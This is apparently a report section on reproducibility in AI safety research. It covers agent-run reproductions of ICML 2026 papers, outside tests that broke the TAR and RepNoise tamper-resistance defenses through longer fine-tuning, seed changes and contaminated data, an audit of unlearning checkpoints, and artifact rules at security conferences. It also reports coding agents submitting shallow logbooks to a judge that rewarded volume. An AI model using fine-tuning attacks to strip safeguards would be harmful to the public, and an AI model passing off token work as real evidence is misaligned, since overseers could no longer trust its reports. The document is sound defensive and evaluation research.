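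All of these figures are for code. There doesn't seem to be a comparable count of how many defense papers come with the defended checkpoint. This gap matters little for the image classifiers in the unlearning papers, because those models are small. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei ran all their experiments, covering 23 unlearning methods, on two graphics processors. The gap matters more for large language models, which cost far more to rebuild.

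### Coding agents and the ICML 2026 papers

Most attempts to reproduce published work happen after the conference has made its decisions. MLRC (2026), the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, has run since 2018 and is now an official track of NeurIPS, with 16 accepted papers in 2026. These papers are written at the usual academic pace, so they can cover only a tiny share of what the conferences publish.

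From July 15 to August 2, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran a much larger reproduction effort with the research site AlphaXiv, called *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Participants used coding agents to try to reproduce papers that ICML had accepted. Each agent published a logbook with a page for each major claim and the commands, scripts and results behind it. An automated judge then decided whether the logbook verified or falsified each claim.

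Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports results for 2,226 papers, for which 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks, or about three per paper. In 51% of the papers, the judge accepted at least one claim as verified, and 266 papers, or 12%, reproduced in full. In 23%, at least one claim was false or contested. These groups overlap because one claim in a paper can hold up while another fails. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results.

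"At least one verified claim" is a low bar, because a logbook covered about five claims on average. But a paper with no verified claims isn't necessarily wrong. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing artifacts and small-scale tests.

Hugging Face's guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), also required them to attempt papers that had no code, data or checkpoint. Agents had to run at least one substantial experiment for each claim where this was feasible, and otherwise label the result as "toy". Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied, and had allocated all of it by the third day.

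### What the automated judge could decide

The judge assessed the evidence in each logbook without repeating the experiments. The most detailed description of its behavior comes from an informal comment by someone who recalculated the leaderboard in reply to ProCreations, the participant then in second place. According to the commenter, a single language model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook. Participants earned two points for a claim they verified or falsified, one for a toy result and none for an inconclusive one.

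Rewarding both verdicts equally was sensible because it gave agents no reason to agree with a paper just to score. But the system also rewarded volume. The two leading participants had 363 and 352 logbooks on the board after 19 days, or more than 18 a day each. Hugging Face staff personally reviewed the winners' logbooks before confirming the prizes, but the published percentages are based mainly on the automated verdicts.

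The commenter also found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical result that the paper stated for values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. One agent tested α at 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, for three network sizes, and found that the result held. It also saw a failure at 0.66 but attributed this to slow convergence. Another agent tested 2/3, at 60 sizes, and found that the result failed. The judge accepted both logbooks because each had evidence for its conclusion.

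Going with the majority of the logbooks wouldn't settle such conflicts, for the same reason that many failed attacks don't prove a defense works. Somebody has to check whether the counterexample is sound, and Abid reports that reviewers overturned some of the supposed falsifications.

Logbooks vary widely in what they test. The agent behind one *Falsification logbook* took only a few seconds to reject all six claims of a paper on reasoning in language models, by redoing arithmetic on the paper's own numbers. For instance, the paper reported a 45% drop in performance, which the agent recalculated as about 35%. Such errors are worth correcting, but the agent never queried a model, so it did not test whether the measurements were right.

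In one of the weaker attempts, JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, chose a paper on a new way for models to process long texts but instead gave ten mathematics problems to a commercial model. The participant expected only toy-scale points, which was reasonable because the experiment did not involve the paper's method.

Agents could check more when official artifacts were available. For a paper on how successive stages of training affect reasoning, the agent that wrote one *Reproduction logbook* used the authors' released datasets and checkpoints. It verified five claims and rejected a sixth, that rewarding a model's reasoning process both reduces shortcuts and improves reasoning. In the released results, the shortcut rate fell from 46% to 38% or 25%, depending on the version, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts also fell, from 43% to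 3% or less.

None of this gives a failure rate for defense claims. The percentages cover ICML papers in general, and the most relevant confirmed problem is a flawed theorem about robustness. Hugging Face also lists a logbook for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but that paper is about whether language models can reliably judge if an attack succeeded, and it doesn't propose a defense.

Even a verified defense claim would need careful reading. The guide let agents replace a closed model with a similar open one, without the "toy" label, if the model was not the paper's contribution. An agent could therefore apply an unlearning method to a different base model, get a similar score and report success without testing the authors' hardened model. An agent that faithfully repeated the authors' attacks would also repeat the attacks' weaknesses. Abid mentions counterexamples that appeared only late in an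 experiment, so shorter runs missed them. Zloczower and colleagues found something similar when they continued malicious fine-tuning for longer than usual.

### Whether code or checklists change reviews

Release rates don't show whether reviewers make better decisions when they have the code or a completed checklist. Authors who share their code may also be more careful in other ways, so a higher acceptance rate among their papers wouldn't show that the code made the difference. The growth in code sharing since 2019 doesn't show this either, because habits in the field changed over the same years as the rules.

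A controlled experiment would have to show the code or checklist to a random subset of reviewers, hide it from the rest, and compare their reviews. Better still, the organizers could include papers with known faults and count how many each group catches. NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its review process every year, with approval from an ethics board. For 2026 it planned one in which reviewers could use a language model for some of their papers but not others. That experiment could show whether the model helps reviewers, but not whether code does, because it does not vary access to code.

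An agent like the one Iversen and colleagues built would make the missing experiment easier to run. They designed it partly for reviewers, who can quickly check its findings against the specific lines of code and passages in the paper that it cites. NeurIPS could give the agent's report to half of the reviewers and see whether they ask for more evidence. For a defense paper, the report could show that the attack code differs from the paper's description of it. To find out whether a stronger attack would succeed, a reviewer would still need a model to attack.

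## What outsiders found when they tested released defenses

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues advised researchers who publish a defense against hostile inputs to release the full source code and the trained model with the paper. They reasoned that even a very careful evaluation can contain subtle but fundamental flaws, and that release is one of the most useful ways to make sure the evaluation is correct. According to their checklist, neglecting to release code and models can invalidate a whole evaluation, as can neglecting to state a threat model.

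Outside testers wanted authors to release the exact model they had evaluated, because results from a different model may not be comparable with those in the paper. They also asked for a one-line script that runs the whole defense on a single input. Developers usually care most about running large tests quickly, but an outsider who is just starting needs something simple and correct.

The advice fits an old principle of cryptography, that designers should assume the attacker knows how their system works. Defenders may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if they can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Tamper-resistance claims rest on a stronger assumption, that the attacker also has the weights, so publishing the checkpoint gives attackers nothing they weren't already assumed to have.

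In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that other researchers quickly showed that most proposed defenses rested on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. The team that re-tested the ICLR 2018 defenses could have spent most of its time on attacks instead of rebuilding the defenses if it had had working models to download.

### TAR: contaminated data and a repeated shuffling order

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a defense for open-weight models. They applied it to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two stages.

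They first trained the model to turn its internal activations into random noise whenever it processed hazardous text. This brought its score on the biosecurity questions down to 27.3%, little better than guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised the score again to 61.6% on average. The second stage deals with those attacks. In each of 750 rounds, the training program simulated a fine-tuning attack of 64 steps on the current model and then adjusted the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. The goal was

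$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(\theta)$$

θ is the released weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. The first loss is small if the attacked model still lacks the targeted knowledge, and the second is small if the model is still useful. The two λ values set the balance between the two losses.

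When Tamirisa and colleagues used a first loss that rewarded wrong predictions, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, and the simulated attacker soon recovered. Rewarding maximum uncertainty about the next word instead kept the attacker from making much progress at any step.

After up to 26 attacks, the defended model averaged 35.2% on the biosecurity questions. The undefended model scored 70.5%, and four other methods scored between 61% and 66%. The defense also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

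Tamirisa and colleagues released the code and models for their defense, TAR. Qi and colleagues then found two problems, and the TAR team gives its own account of both in an appendix to the updated paper.

One problem was a weakness to certain inputs, which an attacker could exploit without changing the model's weights. The TAR team traced it to the data meant to keep the model useful. That data contained a significant amount of the material the model was supposed to forget, so one part of the training worked against the other. After the team cleaned the data and trained new models with the same method and settings, the weakness no longer appeared.

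This did not strictly refute the claim, because the TAR threat model covers fine-tuning but not attacks through inputs. But it would have mattered to anyone who relied on the model, since resistance to fine-tuning offers little protection if an attacker doesn't need to fine-tune.

Qi and colleagues also found that after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, TAR's robustness varied with the order of the attacker's data. The TAR team confirmed this and traced it to a Hugging Face software library. The component that distributes training examples across processors was replacing the team's chosen random seed with a default one. As a result, the attacks in the original tests presented their data only in orders already used to train the defense.

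The team corrected the fault and repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. The defense held for about 500 steps each time, after which the runs diverged. The updated paper therefore reports averages over three seeds and reaffirms the results at 500 steps. The same discovery would have been much worse for the invented virology team, which promised resistance to 1,000 steps.

Nobody could have found either problem from the paper alone. With the code, an outsider could have seen which dataset the team used and searched it for hazardous text, but would first have had to suspect it was there. The seed fault was harder to spot because the error was in a third-party library. An outsider could also have used the code to train a new TAR model and attack it, but the original training took eight high-end GPUs. With the checkpoint, an outsider only had to run the attack more than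 once and notice that the answers differed.

The TAR team had itself found attacks that broke earlier versions of its method, and training against one of them lowered the score after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. But adding more attacks to the same test program would not have exposed a fault that all the attacks shared. Outsiders were useful partly because they set up the test differently.

Releasing an open-weight model is also irreversible, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, so a broken safeguard stays broken in every copy. The team could publish better checkpoints, but it could not recall the contaminated ones.

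### RepNoise: results that changed with the seed

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues proposed another defense against malicious fine-tuning, RepNoise, in *Representation Noising* (NeurIPS 2024). RepNoise tries to turn the model's internal activations on harmful text into noise, while penalizing the model for predicting harmful answers well and rewarding it for still predicting harmless ones. The researchers argue that earlier methods mostly changed a model's last layers and left harmful knowledge intact in earlier layers, where fine-tuning could easily reach it. The defense stopped working when they froze the earliest layers during RepNoise training, which supports this explanation.

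In a test of RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-chat, a classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. Six attacks of different strength raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. The model with RepNoise scored between 0.08 and 0.13 after the same attacks.

All of these results came from a single random seed, 42. In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues report that the defense held out against longer attacks with seed 17 than with seed 42, but failed with seed 7 within the range of attacks in the main results. They acknowledge this sensitivity to the seed as a limitation and left averages over seeds out of the main paper because of it. They also write in the appendix that the seeds "were cherry-picked", but the sentence is probably missing a "not", because they explain elsewhere that they picked 42 at random and did not optimize against it.

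They also reported that the method failed against stronger attacks and on a somewhat different set of harmful questions. A reader of the whole paper could therefore have learned, without running anything, that the defense was fragile. A NeurIPS reviewer who read only the main text would have found a footnote about stronger attacks, a mention of sensitivity to training settings, and a results table based on one seed.

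The appendix does not establish how large the variation is. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* while testing their own rival defense, BECON. They trained Llama-2-7B with each defense, attacked the resulting models, and then asked them 699 malicious questions. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged.

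| Attack setting | Defense | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More passes through the harmful data | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| More passes through the harmful data | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

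RepNoise looks much better than BECON in both settings with the first seed alone, but worse with either of the other seeds. On average, BECON is ahead in one setting and about level with RepNoise in the other.

Nguyen and colleagues had an obvious interest in the outcome. They repeated the test only in the two settings where RepNoise had most clearly beaten their own method, BECON, and used one seed for the other open-weight comparisons in the main paper. Some of BECON's wins might also shrink if the tests were repeated. The size of the swings is still hard to dismiss, because it matches what the RepNoise developers had reported.

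Nguyen and colleagues also found overlap in the data used by earlier studies, including the RepNoise paper, as Qi and colleagues had before them. Those studies drew on a filtered public collection of harmful questions and answers, and the portions for training the defense, attacking it and scoring the result shared samples. Readers of the RepNoise paper would have had no reason to suspect this, because Rosati and colleagues write that they always scored attacked models on unseen samples. Finding the overlap required access to the data but not to a checkpoint.

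### Claims about a checkpoint and claims about a method

A defense paper may claim that a particular model resists attack, or that a method reliably produces models that do. Most present a method, but outsiders who download a checkpoint test only one model.

Let d stand for the random choices made while training the defense, and a for everything the attacker chooses, including the attacker's own seed. Let H(d, a) be the harmfulness of the model after the attack, and τ the highest level that counts as safe. If the authors release the checkpoint from the run d₀, the claim about that checkpoint is

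$$\max_{a} H(d_0, a) \le \tau$$

where a ranges over all attacks within the threat model. The claim about the method is

$$\Pr_{d}\Big[\max_{a} H(d, a) \le \tau\Big] \ge p$$

for some p close to 1. In practice authors usually hope that it will hold for other base models and other kinds of harmful knowledge as well.

A successful attack on the released checkpoint refutes the claim about that checkpoint, but it proves only that the method can fail. If the checkpoint survives, that is little evidence about the method, even if the testers tried every attack that matters. Suppose a method produces a resistant model only once in 20 attempts, on average. A team that trains 20 models with it has a 64% chance of getting at least one resistant model. If the team releases that one, outsiders will confirm a true claim about the model and learn almost nothing about the method. A rule on release would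 therefore also have to specify how many checkpoints to request.

The same distinction affects how to read the RepNoise scores. Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether they changed the seed for the defense training, the attack, or both. If they changed only the attack seed, the relevant score for the defender is 44.35, not the average of 32.33, because a real attacker can try several seeds and keep the best result. If they changed only the defense training seed, the developers could test several models and release the one that scored 15.74, which might be a good model even if the method is unreliable.

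In the TAR case, the weakness to inputs was specific to the models that Tamirisa and colleagues first released. Models produced by the same method with clean data did not show it. The variation after 500 steps, however, remained after the team corrected the fault, so it is probably evidence of how far the method can be trusted.

Results from a rebuilt model may not apply to the released one. Nguyen and colleagues trained their own TAR models to defend against harmful answers in general, and measured harmful scores of 28 or more in every open-weight test. Those scores are poor, but Nguyen's team used a different base model and different settings from the TAR team. The TAR team's own results for harmful requests were also modest, with jailbreaks succeeding after fine-tuning attacks 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary model. Neither set of results shows how well the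 released biosecurity checkpoint resists tampering.

The checkpoint matters most to someone who wants to download a model. A laboratory that plans to use the method on its own model needs evidence about the method, which a single checkpoint can't provide.

### An audit of released unlearning checkpoints

Researchers can rarely study many released checkpoints from the same methods. Shen and Li (2026) did so for unlearning in image classifiers in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*. They found only two collections whose published results an outsider could reproduce for each individual checkpoint, and they used both.

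Researchers usually judge such a model by its accuracy on the removed images, on the images it was supposed to keep, and on new test images. Shen and Li first measured these three accuracies themselves, and 263 checkpoints matched their published values to within two percentage points. They excluded the checkpoints that failed to match, so this count is not a success rate. The excluded checkpoints included all those from a method called SalUn. For 54 of the 55 SalUn checkpoints trained on one common image dataset, only the accuracy on removed images was off, which Shen and Li attributed to a difference in which images were scored.

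They then tested a part of the model that people easily overlook. Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

Training adjusts γ and β in the usual way, while ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The training program estimates the mean μ and variance σ² from the images that pass through and stores them in the checkpoint. The model then uses these stored values for every new image.

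In a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted images, the stored mean and variance (μ and σ²) come only from images the model was meant to keep. In an unlearned model, they depend on the unlearning procedure. Some procedures never update them, and others keep a running average while the weights are still changing. None of the releases included a record of exactly how the stored values were produced.

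Shen and Li kept every trained weight identical, recalculated μ and σ² from a sample of the kept images, and measured the accuracies again. They did this ten times per checkpoint with fresh samples. A checkpoint counted as moved only if its accuracy rose by more than 1.2 percentage points in all ten repeats. They took this margin from the typical spread between seeds in the larger collection. If a checkpoint's true shift were exactly at the margin, each repeat would be like a coin toss, and the chance of ten in a row would be

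$$(1/2)^{10} \approx 0.001$$

They tested 221 checkpoints this way, and 47 (21%) shifted on the removed images. The median shift among those 47 was about 2.2 points. The count would have been 56 with a margin of 1.0 and 31 with a margin of 1.5.

The stored statistics had more likely become outdated as the weights changed than preserved the unwanted images. When Shen and Li swapped removed images for kept ones in the sample, the accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy also rose on kept images in 39 checkpoints and on test images in 40, so the recalculation often improved the model in general.

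Recalculation had a small effect on published verdicts. One of the collections passes a model if its accuracies on removed and test images differ by no more than five points. In one example, recalculation widened the gap from 4.1 to 5.7 points, so a pass became a fail. When Shen and Li applied the shift to the published numbers, twelve verdicts changed across both collections. Four of those changes were larger than recalculation alone could produce in models that had unlearned nothing, and only two of the four also held up in all ten repeats.

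The most useful result on the question of checkpoints and methods concerns a method whose average shift was within the margin, even though eight of its 45 checkpoints had moved. Anyone who read only the average would have called the method stable and been wrong about those eight checkpoints.

A reader with only the paper could not have discovered any of this. With the code, Shen and Li could tell whether a procedure updated its statistics on batches that included removed images, and this predicted fairly well which methods would be affected. But they found no shortcut for predicting which individual checkpoints would be affected, so they had to test each one. That took less than 40 minutes for all ten repeats on a slice of one graphics processor.

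Outside tests can also contain errors. The first version of the testers' procedure had a fault that roughly doubled the largest average shift, from 2.5 to 5.0 points. Developers and testers therefore need each other's code to check the results.

The audit does not carry over to most language models, because they compute the mean or scale for normalization afresh from each input and store no running statistics to recalculate. Shen and Li also tested a stored quantity that any model can have, the scales used to compress it into lower-precision numbers. The results did not change for any of the 118 image classifiers, including 47 that use the transformer design, as language models do. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't measure how stable unlearning results are in a language model.

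The audit also included no attacker. Even if a checkpoint's numbers stay the same under harmless recalculation, someone may still be able to recover its removed knowledge by fine-tuning it.

### Which defenses outsiders choose to test

These cases are not a random sample. TAR and RepNoise are well-known methods for a problem many researchers care about, and people who propose a new defense for open-weight models need something to compare it with. Shen and Li could test only collections with unusually good records. Outsiders may never try an obscure defense with a broken checkpoint, and they can't test a model that was withheld.

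Defenses that survive testing probably get less notice, because a team that tries and fails to break one may not write it up. Teams that release their models may also be more careful than those that don't. If so, the failures of released defenses would understate how often unreleased ones fail.

Some defenses have held up at least in part. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues still counted a 2017 defense by Madry and others among the strongest known, although its evaluation did not follow every item on the checklist in their guide. (Madry co-wrote the guide.) When TAR's developers repeated attacks with different data orders, its resistance at 500 steps was consistent in nearly all of them. In tests by Zloczower and colleagues, one defense held up on one model.

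The defenses did worse under the longest attacks. Nguyen and colleagues measured harmful scores of 54.9 for TAR, 55.8 for RepNoise and 52.5 for their own BECON after 100 passes through the harmful data. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Slowing an attacker can still be useful, but how useful depends on how much computing the threat model allows.

To estimate how often defense claims fail, someone would have to draw a random sample of papers, put similar effort into attacking each defense, and publish the failed attacks along with the successful ones. For papers without a released checkpoint, they would have to test rebuilt models.

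## How security conferences enforce artifact sharing

The 2026 USENIX Security Symposium required authors to share their artifacts or convince the reviewers that they couldn't. It is one of the four leading computer security conferences, and none of the other three had as strict a rule that year. If a company withheld its code and the reviewers didn't accept its reasons, its paper could be excluded from the program, whereas at NeurIPS a company that withholds its code only has to answer "no" on a checklist.

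Mandatory artifact sharing grew out of artifact evaluation, in which a separate committee checks that a paper's artifacts are available, work, and reproduce its results. Papers that pass receive badges. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani and Rossow, 2026) reports that a software engineering conference introduced the process in 2011 as a voluntary one, and that most leading venues now have a version of it. For its 2024 symposium, USENIX only encouraged authors with accepted papers to take part. In 2025 it made sharing mandatory and had authors list the artifacts they would release later. For 2026 it required the artifacts at submission, so that reviewers could use them before deciding on the paper.

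### The USENIX Security procedure in 2026

Suppose the invented company had submitted its virology paper to the first of USENIX Security's two review cycles for 2026. The paper would have needed to show its relevance to systems security, because the conference rejects machine learning papers that don't. It would also have needed a threat model. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) requires one in every paper on the security of machine learning, covering the attackers, the parts of the system they can reach, and how general and practical the attack is. The NeurIPS and ICML review forms have no such requirement.

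USENIX required papers due on August 26, 2025 to include an appendix of up to one page called "Open Science". The appendix had to list every artifact needed to evaluate the paper's contribution and tell reviewers how to get each one through an anonymous link. If the appendix is missing, USENIX rejects the paper without reviewing it.

USENIX includes models among its examples of artifacts. It doesn't say specifically when authors must provide one, so the requirement depends on whether reviewers need the model to evaluate the contribution. This standard gives reviewers much stronger grounds to request a defended checkpoint than the NeurIPS rules do.

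A team that withheld anything had to explain why in the appendix. If the reviewers rejected the explanation, USENIX required the team to submit the artifact or lose the paper's place at the conference.

Authors learned on December 4 whether USENIX had conditionally accepted their paper. Those accepted then had one week to send the evaluation committee the original anonymous link to their artifacts and a copy in a permanent repository, such as Zenodo. The committee checked that everything promised was public, matched what the reviewers had seen, and covered the paper's main contributions. It announced its decisions on January 13, two days before the final papers were due. According to USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*, a paper that fails this check loses its acceptance, even if the only problem is a missed deadline.

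Authors could avoid the check by ticking a box on the submission form to say that artifact evaluation did not apply to their paper. The box was presumably meant for work with no artifacts, such as pure theory.

Tests of whether the artifacts run and reproduce the results came later and were optional. Authors who wanted them had until January 29 to submit a guide that linked each major claim to the steps for reproducing it. At least two committee members reviewed each submission, and for about four weeks they could help the authors fix problems.

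A "Results Reproduced" badge on a defense paper would show that a committee member had reproduced its results, but not that anyone had tested the defense with adaptive attacks. The committee member would have run the team's own attack code, so the check could easily have missed the seed fault in TAR.

### Exceptions for sensitive artifacts

In its call for papers, USENIX gives three examples of reasons to withhold an artifact. A license may forbid sharing it, attackers might use a new method before anyone has deployed a defense, or the release might harm study participants. In its call for artifacts, USENIX adds confidentiality agreements and ethical concerns, for instance about interview transcripts or zero-day exploits (attacks on unpatched flaws).

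These are only examples, so a team could argue that its checkpoint is too dangerous to publish. But the examples come from ordinary security research, where the danger often passes. USENIX expects researchers who find a flaw to tell the responsible company promptly, and it lets authors keep an accepted paper secret until the first day of the symposium. Once the company has fixed the flaw, much of the reason for withholding the exploit is gone, whereas knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous remains a risk indefinitely.

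An exception covers only the artifact that needs it. If the reviewers agreed that the virology team should keep its weights private, the team would still have to publish its training code, its attack scripts and any harmless data. At NeurIPS it could withhold all of these.

For sensitive artifacts, USENIX recommends the restricted-access feature that repositories such as Zenodo offer. The file is stored permanently, but people have to request access, which the authors control. Authors with both sensitive and non-sensitive artifacts may need two deposits, one restricted and one public. If they restrict artifacts that aren't sensitive, USENIX withdraws the paper's acceptance.

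USENIX does not say which access requests authors must grant or how quickly they must respond. A team that claims its model resists tampering could therefore decide who tests that claim. The NeurIPS rules for gated datasets are stricter on this point.

USENIX also lets authors who can't publish an artifact apply for the Functional and Reproduced badges through confidential evaluation. Committee members must keep the material secret and delete it afterwards. The virology team could use this route to have at least two outsiders run its checkpoint.

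The committee does not check whether an artifact is safe to publish. Rani and Rossow studied a related problem, insecure code in published artifacts. They ran automated scanners on 1,388 artifacts from the four leading conferences and got 132,431 warnings. They examined some of these by hand and found that about 45% of those pointed to a plausible security risk. One artifact builds system commands from an address the user types in. This is harmless in the original experiment, but if someone put the same code behind a public website, an attacker could run commands on the server.

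Bad code and hazardous knowledge are different problems, but in both cases evaluators check that the artifact is there and works. The Zenodo deposits in Rani and Rossow's sample had been downloaded 1,283 times on average, which gives some idea of how far released material spreads, although some downloads may have come from evaluators.

### The ethics analysis

In 2026 USENIX Security also required a one-page appendix called "Ethical Considerations". It had to contain a stakeholder-based ethics analysis unless authors justified using another approach.

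For this analysis, authors identify everyone the work might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself. They describe how the research affected each group and how publication might affect it now and in the future. USENIX suggests starting with the principles of the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research: beneficence, respect for persons, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Authors should consider violations of people's rights as well as tangible harms such as financial loss. They then describe what they did to reduce the harms and which ones remain. Finally, they explain why they decided to do the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it.

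The virology team would have to consider people who might be harmed by an engineered virus if the unlearning failed. It should also consider people who would be at risk if a company relied on an untested defense. USENIX doesn't specifically ask about harm from withholding an artifact, but it expects authors to consider all possible stakeholders, so it would be hard to leave out this second group.

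USENIX warns authors against making a decision first and then looking for an ethical argument to support it. They should ask how someone outside the project would judge the work. They can't rely on approval from a university ethics board or on the precedent of similar research. USENIX also says the right choice is sometimes not to publish the research, or not to do it at all.

Reviewers can compare the two appendices, so a team that describes the risks of publication as small in one will have trouble arguing in the other that its checkpoint is too dangerous to share.

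### CCS, S&P and NDSS

The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) has a similar but softer rule. Its 2026 *Call for Papers* requires an Open Science appendix that lists the necessary artifacts, explicitly including models, and justifies any omission. The acceptable reasons for omission are much the same as at USENIX Security. If authors can't share everything, CCS encourages them to provide partial, synthetic or redacted versions that still let reviewers assess the method.

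CCS allows but doesn't require reviewers to reject a paper when its authors withhold an artifact without a convincing reason and reviewers can't properly evaluate a central contribution without it. After acceptance, CCS only encourages authors to move their artifacts to a stable public repository, and artifact evaluation is optional. Reviewers could therefore see a model checkpoint that never becomes public.

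CCS addresses large files more fully than the machine learning conferences do. Authors may submit a representative subset of any artifact too big to host anonymously, such as a dataset over 1 GB. That wouldn't work for the virology team's 14 GB checkpoint, since part of a model can't stand in for the whole. But authors whose artifacts can't be reduced may contact the program chairs, who may be able to arrange storage that hides the authors' identity.

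ACM CCS also lets only a paper's assigned reviewers access its artifacts. A reviewer who shares an artifact or downloads it for personal use can be removed from the program committee and banned from future submissions. CCS follows USENIX's 2026 ethics guidelines but requires an ethics section only from papers that raise ethical concerns.

In 2026, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) strongly encouraged authors to submit artifacts for accepted papers but didn't require it. It allowed delayed release, for instance of an exploit under embargo, but would not evaluate proprietary artifacts that would never become public. A company that planned to keep its checkpoint private permanently could seek a badge at USENIX Security but not at S&P.

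IEEE S&P also sets a limit of about a day on the experiments that evaluators run. If an experiment takes longer, authors should design a smaller version and explain why it still supports the paper. This is sensible for most research but awkward for tamper resistance, where a smaller experiment can mean a weaker attack.

The fourth leading conference, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), also let authors choose whether to submit artifacts in 2026.

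### The change for 2027

USENIX has since softened some of its wording. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 symposium "encourages" authors to release all necessary artifacts as far as confidentiality and "industry protections" allow. The Open Science appendix is still mandatory, but the ethics appendix is now only strongly recommended. Authors get three extra days to upload artifacts. The call doesn't specify what happens if reviewers reject an explanation, although in 2026 USENIX put that rule in its separate call for artifacts.

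The new rule suits dangerous models better in one respect. Authors who can't publish an artifact should still submit it to the reviewers in confidence, if at all possible, and say that it won't become public. The 2026 USENIX call for papers offered no such arrangement, so authors with sensitive material were more likely to give reviewers only an explanation. Under the 2027 rule, the virology team could let reviewers test the weights without putting them online. If USENIX accepts a paper, the authors still have to publish every submitted artifact that can be made public.

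The first decisions under this rule were due on December 3, 2026, so it is too early to know how it works in practice.

### Badge counts before and after the mandate

The statistics page *USENIX Security* counts the badges that the conference has awarded. The percentages here are shares of the papers with an "available" badge:

| Symposium | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
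| 2023, voluntary | 138 | 119 (86%) | 96 (70%) |
| 2024, voluntary | 142 | 126 (89%) | 99 (70%) |
| 2025, sharing mandatory | 394 | 204 (52%) | 150 (38%) |
| 2026, first cycle only | 149 | 51 (34%) | 44 (30%) |

In the first year of the mandate, the number of papers with an "available" badge nearly tripled, while the number whose results evaluators had reproduced rose by only about half. Most of the additional authors seem to have done only what the rule required.

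The jump probably exaggerates the change in sharing. Before 2025, authors could put their code on a website without applying for a badge, and the table doesn't count those papers. The table also doesn't account for growth in the number of accepted papers. Artifact evaluation has also grown quickly without a mandate. According to *Security Conferences*, NDSS evaluated artifacts for 38 papers in 2024, 63 in 2025 and 114 in 2026, and reproduced the results of 70 of the 114.

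A study covering a longer period suggests that the mandate mattered less for sharing than the badge counts imply. In *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) built a program to find artifact links and ran it on nearly 9,000 papers from the four leading conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily throughout and varied a lot between subfields. Recent policy changes coincided with a clear move to more stable hosting services, but not consistently with an increase in sharing.

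According to USENIX Security's *Badges*, the conference stopped accepting GitHub and similar development sites for its "available" badge in 2025. Authors can edit or delete a GitHub repository at any time. With a permanent copy, someone can test a defense claim on the same checkpoint years later, when attacks have improved.

*ReproDB*, a database of evaluation results from 13 security and systems conferences, describes open-science policies as the most effective way to increase participation in artifact evaluation. Vansteenhuyse and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, but they looked at whether papers link to artifacts at all. Both can be right if many authors were already sharing their code and the mandate brought them into formal evaluation.

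Artifact links usually work, at least for recent papers. Rani and Rossow tried to collect 1,916 artifacts from 2023 to 2025, and only 24 attempts failed. However, 504 of the artifacts they obtained contained no source code. Some of these may still have been complete, since an artifact can be a dataset or a set of documents.

These counts don't show how the exceptions work in practice. There don't seem to be public figures for how many authors asked to withhold an artifact or how many of those requests reviewers granted, and the badge lists include only artifacts that passed. USENIX Security's program chairs wrote a transparency report between the two 2026 cycles about how they run the conference and make decisions, which would be a natural place for such figures. The figures matter because if reviewers accept nearly every excuse, the mandate is only slightly stricter than the NeurIPS checklist.

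### Machine learning defenses among the badged papers

Some machine learning defenses have gone through this process. secartifacts' *Results*, which lists the badges from the first 2026 cycle of USENIX Security, includes at least four whose titles clearly describe a defense:

| Paper | What it defends against | Highest badge |
|---|---|---|
| *Lethe* | Backdoors, or hidden triggers for bad behavior, in language models | Available |
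| *Sy-FAR* | Hostile inputs | Available |
| *United We Defend* | Attempts to find out whose data a model was trained on | Functional |
| *Fend for Yourself!* | Backdoors in models that several parties train together | Reproduced |

All four papers shared artifacts, and evaluators reproduced the results of one. Authors choose which badges to apply for, so the other three did not necessarily fail a test. The list contains only successes, so it can't be used to calculate a pass rate for defenses.

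IEEE S&P's *Accepted Artifacts* lists 54 papers for 2026. Evaluators reproduced the results of 36 of them, or two-thirds, a much higher share than at USENIX Security. A high share is to be expected when the process is voluntary, since authors who doubt that their code will work can choose not to take part. *EnchTable*, a method for restoring safety training in fine-tuned language models, has only the "available" badge, while a study of how well language models resist jailbreaks has all three badges.

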